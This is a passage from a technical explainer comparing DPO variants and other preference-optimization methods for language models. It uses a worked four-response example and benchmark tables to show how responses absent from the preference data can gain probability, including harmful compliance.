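| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.5 | 26.9 | 29.0 | 30.0 (Bounded DPO) |
| Summaries, average win rate | 64.4 | 62.3 | 65.9 | 67.5 (Cal-DPO) |
| Dialogue, average win rate | 64.3 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 69.1 (Cal-DPO) |

The supervised term did worse than plain DPO in three of the five tests, and DPOP did worse in two. Each paper's own method came first every time, which is common when researchers tune their own method more carefully than the alternatives. The supervised term lowered the mathematics score here, although it had raised accuracy by 11 points for Pang and colleagues. Their model was much larger and trained on correct solutions to the same kind of problem, so imitation was more useful.

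### Testing changes before making them

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, a September 2026 extension of earlier work by Chen and colleagues, describes a method called ComPO. It tests 1,600 or more small random changes to the model's last layer, and counts a change as favourable only if the preferred responses become more likely on average and the dispreferred ones less likely. A change that makes both more likely, or both less likely, doesn't count, even if the gap widens. ComPO then moves the model towards the favourable changes and away from the others, but skips the update if 20% or fewer were favourable. It doesn't test the combined update, so that update may not meet the same condition.

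The researchers used ComPO after DPO, on 100 pairs whose two responses had similar probabilities under the reference model. Compared with DPO on all the pairs, this raised the length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.1% to 26.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 32.6% to 35.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On Arena-Hard, another test of general helpfulness, Mistral's score fell from 14.4% to 10.5%, perhaps because its answers became shorter.

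The likelihoods moved in the intended direction, but only slightly. In one trial with Llama, the preferred response became about 3% more likely and the dispreferred one about 10% less likely. The researchers report such measurements for just two models and describe them as a check on training. These measurements don't show that the benchmark gains came from preventing displacement.

### How harmful compliance can still rise

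All of these losses depend only on the probabilities of labelled responses. In the earlier four-response example, suppose a policy R gives the clear refusal (A) 50%, the curt refusal (B) 10%, harmful compliance (C) 35% and nonsense (D) 5%. The clear refusal is five times as likely as the curt one, as in policies P and Q, so R has the same DPO loss as they do. The clear refusal is also as likely as under the reference model, so R incurs no DPOP penalty. Yet harmful compliance has risen from 15% to 35%, because it gained all the probability that the curt refusal lost.

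The table gives each loss with β at 1. Harmful compliance is 15% under the reference model and P, 35% under R and 83% under Q:

| Loss | Reference model | P | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| DPO with supervised term, α = 1 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 2.59 |
| DPOP, λ = 1 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Bounded DPO | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 1.30 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
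| Cal-DPO | 1.19 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 9.61 |

Most of the anchors rule out Q, in that they give it a higher loss than at the start of training. DPO-Shift does not at this setting. But every loss in the table is lower for R than for the reference model, so R counts as an improvement under all of them, even though it complies more than twice as often. ComPO's test would reject R because the clear refusal has not gained probability, but it would accept a version that gives the clear refusal 50.1% and harmful compliance 34.9%.

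The supervised term favours P over R because P makes the clear refusal more likely. But it has the same value for P as for a policy that moves the 5% for nonsense to harmful compliance, because both policies give A and B the same probabilities.

With only four responses, raising A's probability far enough leaves little for C. But a real model has far more possible responses, and a particular 200-token refusal might have a probability of 4 in 10²⁰. Making it 148 times more likely, as Cal-DPO's target requires, still leaves almost all the probability on other responses. Whether the model refuses more often therefore depends on whether other refusals also become more likely, which the loss doesn't require.

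Few of the experiments would have detected a change like the one from the reference model to R. The main tests of DPO-Shift, ACPO, Bounded DPO, Cal-DPO, reward calibration and ComPO cover general helpfulness, instruction following, reasoning or image questions, not how often a model complies with harmful requests. Their likelihood measurements cover the labelled responses, whose probabilities look satisfactory under R.

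Holding up the preferred response can also do harm if that response is bad, as most preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF appear to be. Plain DPO only requires an unsafe preferred answer to become more likely relative to a worse one, so the probabilities of both can fall. Adding a supervised term or an upward target trains the model to produce the unsafe answer. Imitation also lowers quality when the responses in the data are worse than the model's own, as Geng and colleagues found.

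## Can the responses nobody labelled be constrained?

To limit harmful compliance, a developer has to constrain responses that are not in the preference data. Some methods add a term to the loss or change its form. Others take more compute because they sample from the policy during training, so that the calculation includes responses the policy has started to produce.

### A part of the DPO loss that needs no labels

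Guo and colleagues split the DPO loss into a preference term and a regularizer. For one pair, let d be the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one. The loss is then

$$-\log\sigma(d) = -\frac{d}{2} + g(d), \qquad g(d) = -\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(d)+\log\sigma(-d)\big]$$

The preference term, −d/2, falls steadily as the preferred response gains on the other. The regularizer, g, is lowest when d is zero, as if the two responses were tied, and grows in both directions. Swapping the labels turns d into −d, which doesn't change g, so a developer can compute g for any two responses without knowing which is better.

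The same split applies to the whole distribution of responses. If the regularizer covers every pair of possible responses, it reaches its minimum only when the policy equals the reference model. DPO computes the regularizer only on labelled pairs, where it depends only on d and ignores any change that the two responses share. Guo and colleagues identify this restriction to labelled pairs as the cause of likelihood underdetermination. The preference term can't constrain that shared change either, because for a single pair it also depends only on d.

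They prove that the full regularizer would remove the freedom if its weight is large enough for an optimal policy to exist. That policy multiplies the reference probability of every unlabelled response by the same number k, that of preferred responses by more than k, and that of dispreferred responses by less than k.

### Treating all the unlabelled responses as one

The full regularizer requires a sum over every possible response. The method that Guo and colleagues propose, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), avoids this by lumping all the unlabelled responses into one "hyper response", H. Its probability is 1 minus the probabilities of the labelled responses, so computing it takes almost no extra work. If the three possible pairs have equal weight, the loss for one record is proportional to

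$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) + g(r_w - r_H) + g(r_l - r_H)$$

where each r is an implicit reward, with H treated as a single response. The loss is the DPO loss plus two artificial ties, one between H and each labelled response.

In the earlier four-response example, the reference model gives the clear refusal (A) 50%, the curt refusal (B) 30%, harmful compliance (C) 15% and nonsense (D) 5%. H combines C and D, so its reference probability is 20%. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives A 75.8%, B 10.0% and H 14.2%. The full regularizer would also determine how H's probability is split, with 10.7% for C and 3.6% for D. PRO does not constrain this split, so the probability of harmful compliance could be anywhere from 0% to 14.2%.

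PRO does rule out some policies that the anchors on labelled responses allowed. Policy R, which raised harmful compliance to 35% by taking probability from the curt refusal, has a PRO loss of 2.09, slightly above the reference model's 2.08. The loss is 1.76 for policy P and 3.99 for policy Q, which complies 83% of the time. But P's loss would not change if all the probability it gives to nonsense moved to harmful compliance.

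Even the worst split of H keeps harmful compliance below its original 15%, but only because harmful compliance originally made up most of H. If the reference model had given C 1% and D 19%, the same 14.2% total would allow harmful compliance to rise fourteenfold. Guo and colleagues argue that this freedom matters little because nearly all unlabelled responses start out very unlikely and the fixed total limits how much any of them can grow.

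That limit is very loose for a real language model. Two specific long responses together have almost no probability, so H has almost 100% both before and after training. Fixing that total does not determine how often the model refuses. For the same reason, r_H is almost exactly zero, and Guo and colleagues set it to zero in all their reported experiments. The loss then pulls each labelled response towards its starting probability. With β at 0.1, the optimum makes the preferred response about 1,900 times more likely and the dispreferred one about 1,900 times less likely. In practice, PRO is therefore another anchor on labelled responses, similar to Cal-DPO.

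It is an effective one. The table shows the best results from several values of β after training a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | MT-Bench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 4.87 | 2.4 |
| DPO | 18.4 | 5.52 | 19.2 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 5.98 | 25.7 |
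| Noise contrastive alignment | 17.2 | 6.03 | 26.4 |
| PRO, pairs | 20.2 | 6.06 | 29.0 |
| PRO, separate labels | 20.5 | 6.06 | 30.1 |

PRO can also learn from very unbalanced data. Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the desired responses in HH-RLHF, leaving about 100 undesired responses for each desired one. They trained Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters, one with PRO and one with KTO, and had a judge compare their answers with the dataset's preferred ones. At first, PRO won only 5.6% of the comparisons and KTO 22.6%, and both models produced repetitive, meaningless text. Raising β by a factor of 10 or 100 didn't solve the problem. Raising the regularizer's weight from 2.5 to 17.5 increased PRO's win rate to 57.2%, compared with 53.4% when it was trained on the full dataset.

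The result shows a regularizer that uses no labels can prevent collapse when most of the labels only indicate what to avoid. It doesn't mean the discarded labels were harmful, because the researchers tuned the regularizer's weight for the unbalanced data but kept the default for the full-data run.

### What happens when the penalty covers only labelled responses

Pipano and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis by changing the RLHF objective. They replace the KL divergence with a more general penalty:

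$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, f(t_y), \qquad t_y = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Choosing f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence. Suppose a developer computes this sum only over labelled responses, so that the policy can move any amount of probability to unlabelled ones without penalty. The researchers prove that deriving a direct preference loss from this defective objective gives the same loss as deriving it from the original, so we can't tell from the DPO loss which objective the developer intended.

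The optimal policies for the two objectives can be very different. In the four-response example, suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to both the clear refusal and harmful compliance, and 0 to the other two. With β at 1, the optimal policies are:

| | KL penalty on all responses | KL penalty on A and B only | SquaredPO penalty on A and B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear refusal | 64.2% | 18.4% | 50.0% |
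| B: curt refusal | 14.2% | 4.1% | 17.0% |
| C: harmful compliance | 19.3% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| D: nonsense | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

The policies in the first two columns have the same odds of A over B and therefore the same DPO loss. In the second, A falls to 37% of its original probability even though no response has a higher reward. This happens because the function t log t, where t is the ratio of A's new probability to its original one, is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. Making A less likely therefore reduces the penalty, and the lost probability can move to C without adding to the penalty.

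More generally, if some unlabelled response has a reward at least as high as those of all the labelled ones, every optimal policy for the defective objective cuts the probability of each labelled response by at least a factor of e. Pipano and colleagues consider this condition mild, because a typical prompt has only two labelled responses and a vast number of unlabelled ones. The result doesn't prove that DPO training will reach one of these optimal policies.

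They derive two conditions for choosing a better f:

- As t approaches zero, the slope of f must go to minus infinity. Otherwise the optimal policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the derivation of the loss fails. (This version assumes that the slope has a limit.)
- The minimum of f must be at t = 1 or above, so that the penalty doesn't reward a fall below the starting probability.

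KL divergence meets only the first condition. SquaredPO uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which meets both, and its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\log t_w}{t_w} - \beta\,\frac{\log t_l}{t_l}\right)$$

This is the DPO loss with β divided by t, so a response that has become half as likely has twice the effective β. In the last column of the table, the new penalty keeps A at 50%, but harmful compliance still more than doubles because nothing penalizes unlabelled responses. The proof shows that the second condition is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

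In the experiment on Reddit summaries, preferred responses that became less likely often recovered under SquaredPO. Of those whose probability fell in the first epoch, only 4.2% kept falling through the fourth, compared with nearly all under DPO. The researchers also tested χPO, an earlier method whose f has its minimum at 0.57, between DPO's and SquaredPO's. After four epochs, its win rate against the starting model was 48.3%, also between theirs.

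SquaredPO may avoid damage partly by changing the model very little. If t is a response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, (log t)/t peaks when t equals e, so making a preferred response more than 2.7 times as likely doesn't reduce the loss further. The loss also falls much faster than DPO's when the dispreferred response loses probability. With the experiments' β of 0.01, lowering that response's log probability by 5 cuts the SquaredPO loss from 0.69 to 0.0006 but the DPO loss only to 0.67. DPO can therefore change the model much more at the same β. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show whether SquaredPO has a better trade-off or just stops sooner.

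### Training the policy to match a reward model

A reward model can score responses that no judge has compared. Fisch and colleagues use this in reward distillation, which trains the policy to reproduce a reward model's score differences. For any two responses, the loss is

$$\left(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}\right)^2$$

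The target is a finite number, so a pair with a unanimous label no longer pushes the dispreferred response's probability towards zero. The loss still stays the same when both responses' probabilities change by the same factor, so distilling only the scores of A and B would give policies P and Q the same loss. Adding the pairs A–C and A–D would determine all four probabilities. In general, if the training pairs cover all possible responses, the best policy is the same as RLHF's.

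This takes less compute than reinforcement learning because the reward model can score all the responses once, in parallel, before training begins. To cover responses outside the dataset, developers also have to generate them, but they don't need new ones after every update. A fixed collection can still miss responses that become common only during training.

The reward model may also be wrong about unlabelled responses. Fisch and colleagues therefore propose a pessimistic version, where the goal is a policy that improves on the reference model even under the least favourable of several reward models. Each reward model has an optimal policy, and they prove that the solution is whichever of these policies has the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π). In practice, they train the policy's implicit reward to match whichever reward model is currently closest to it, and add that KL divergence as a penalty.

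The experiments used Reddit summaries, with a reward model's scores standing in for true quality. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, selected to create a misleading link between length and quality. The longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. When it won in half of the pairs or fewer, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and the best method generally used five reward models trained on data with different length biases. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best.

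The gains were small without an artificial bias. On a dataset of helpfulness comparisons, the five-model version won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. Adding the KL penalty to DPO without distillation gave no advantage over distillation in the summary experiment. The improvement therefore seems to have come mainly from replacing win-or-loss labels with scores. The experiments reused the preference pairs for distillation, so they don't show how well distillation controls other responses.

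### Limiting how much a good response can gain

A different approach uses separate labels to set a ceiling on each response's probability. If a judge would accept a share α of the reference model's responses to a prompt, a policy that produced only those responses, in their original proportions, would multiply the probability of each by 1/α. If both refusals in the four-response example are acceptable, α is 80%. Multiplying by 1.25 then gives A 62.5% and B 37.5%, leaving nothing for harmful compliance or nonsense.

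Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, build a loss around this ceiling. Let Δ be the change in a response's log probability since the start of training. The losses for single responses are

$$(1+\alpha)\log(1+e^{\Delta})-\Delta\ \text{(preferred)}, \qquad (1-\alpha)\log(1+e^{\Delta})\ \text{(dispreferred)}$$

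The loss for a preferred response is lowest when the response is 1/α times as likely as under the reference model. When α is 0.5, the target is twice the reference probability, whereas Cal-DPO aims for 148 times when β is 0.1. An earlier method used the ratio of dispreferred to preferred probabilities. This ratio has no upper limit and made training unstable.

With unlimited labels and a flexible enough model, the policy converges to the distribution of preferred responses, so the probability of every response is determined. The proof assumes that the reference model's output is a mixture of the preferred and dispreferred responses in the data, with the same mixing weight α for every prompt. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that α may vary between prompts. Many of their training responses also came from models other than the reference model, through UltraFeedback. With limited data, a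 response that never appears in the dataset contributes nothing to the loss, so its probability remains unconstrained.

The method costs about as much as DPO and generates no text during training. On 15,732 separately labelled UltraFeedback responses, it gave Llama-8B a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of 17.3, compared with 15.7 for the earlier ratio method and 9.3 for KTO. On a second dataset, which also allowed a comparison with DPO, the results depended on the model:

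| Training | Qwen-1.5B | Qwen-3B | Llama-3B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 7.1 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 16.0 |
| Relative density ratio, separate labels | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |

### A KL penalty on fresh samples

Sampling from the policy is the most direct way to find out which unlabelled responses have gained probability. Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds RLHF's KL penalty to DPO. HyPO computes the DPO loss on the preference dataset and estimates the penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), from responses that the current policy generates. These responses need no labels, because the penalty uses only their probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

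The samples have to be fresh because KL(π ‖ π_ref) is an average over the policy's own responses. Pessimistic distillation instead penalises KL(π_ref ‖ π), an average over the reference model's responses, which developers can generate once before training. This penalty takes less compute but is much less sensitive to new behaviour. If a response's probability rises from one in a million to 5% and all the others shrink in proportion, KL(π_ref ‖ π) is only 0.05, while KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 0.49.

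The KL penalty also determines the split between unlabelled responses, a split that PRO's hyper response leaves free. Among policies that make A five times as likely as B, the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π_ref) gives A 65.2%, B 13.0%, C 16.3% and D 5.4%. C and D keep their original three-to-one ratio. But harmful compliance stays near the reference model's 15%, because the penalty doesn't depend on which responses are harmful. It can therefore keep a model safe only if the reference model is already safe.

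On the summarization task, HyPO had a lower KL divergence than DPO and a higher win rate as judged by GPT-4. It also did better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback. HyPO needs no reward model, but it does have to sample text. Guo and colleagues put sampling at 10 to 100 times slower than training, so they used the hyper response instead.

### How much a KL limit guarantees

DPO's guarantee requires global coverage, which limits how much more likely any policy can make a response than the reference model does. Song and colleagues prove that online reinforcement learning needs a weaker condition, local coverage, in which the limit applies only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If an algorithm stays within that divergence, a reward model's errors on responses that only more distant policies produce do no harm.

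Local coverage can still be very weak. Song and colleagues note that a policy with a KL divergence of ε can make a response with probability π(y) roughly

$$e^{\varepsilon/\pi(y)}$$

times as likely as under the reference model. With a KL divergence of just 2, a policy could give a response a probability of 10% even though the reference model gives it less than one in ten billion. The reward model has probably never seen anything like that response during training, so its score could be badly wrong. The theory therefore has to assume that such ratios stay reasonably small.

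Averaging over prompts can also hide a large KL divergence on a few of them. If the divergence is 5 on one prompt in 100 and zero on the rest, the average is only 0.05, which would look harmless in a training log. A penalty estimated from a few samples per prompt can also miss a rare response.

### Labelling what the policy now produces

In iterative DPO, a judge compares the policy's new responses after each round, which adds information that a KL penalty lacks. A harmful response that gained probability in one round can then be marked as dispreferred in the next. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, this made 99.9% of responses safe after four rounds. GRPO uses the same principle but generates new samples throughout training.

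Each round of iterative DPO requires at least two new responses per prompt and a judgement of each pair. It takes more compute to generate extra responses to avoid pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers.

The DPO loss also remains relative within each round, so probability can move to new responses until the next round of sampling. Like GRPO, iterative DPO can't correct harmful responses that it rarely samples or that the judge overrates. Song and colleagues' guarantee for reinforcement learning doesn't automatically extend to iterative DPO, because their analysis excludes methods that use new preference labels.

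A developer can combine several of these methods, for example by adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to iterative DPO. The table lists what each anchor fixes by itself:

| Anchor | What it fixes | What stays free | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised term | Pushes up the recorded preferred response | How the remaining probability is divided | Accuracy in school mathematics of 73.1%, against 61.8% for DPO |
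| PRO | The labelled responses and the total for all others | The split among unlabelled responses | IFEval score of 29.0, against 19.2 for DPO |
| SquaredPO | Resists large falls in labelled responses | All unlabelled responses | Win rate of 51.0% after four epochs, against 34.7% for DPO |
| Reward distillation | Score differences between the responses in the training pairs | The level of each unconnected group of responses | Better summaries than DPO when the data favoured short ones |
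| KL(π_ref ‖ π) | Keeps the reference model's usual responses likely | Mostly responses that the reference model rarely gives | No gain over distillation when added to DPO |
| Relative density ratio | A ceiling on the gain of each preferred response | Responses missing from the data | AlpacaEval score of 17.3, against 9.3 for KTO |
| KL(π ‖ π_ref) on fresh samples | Average distance from the reference model | Rare responses, a few unusual prompts and any harm already in the reference model | Higher win rate and lower KL divergence than DPO on summaries |
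| Iterative DPO | Relative odds of responses that the policy currently gives | Rare responses and those that the judge misjudges | 99.9% safe responses after four rounds |
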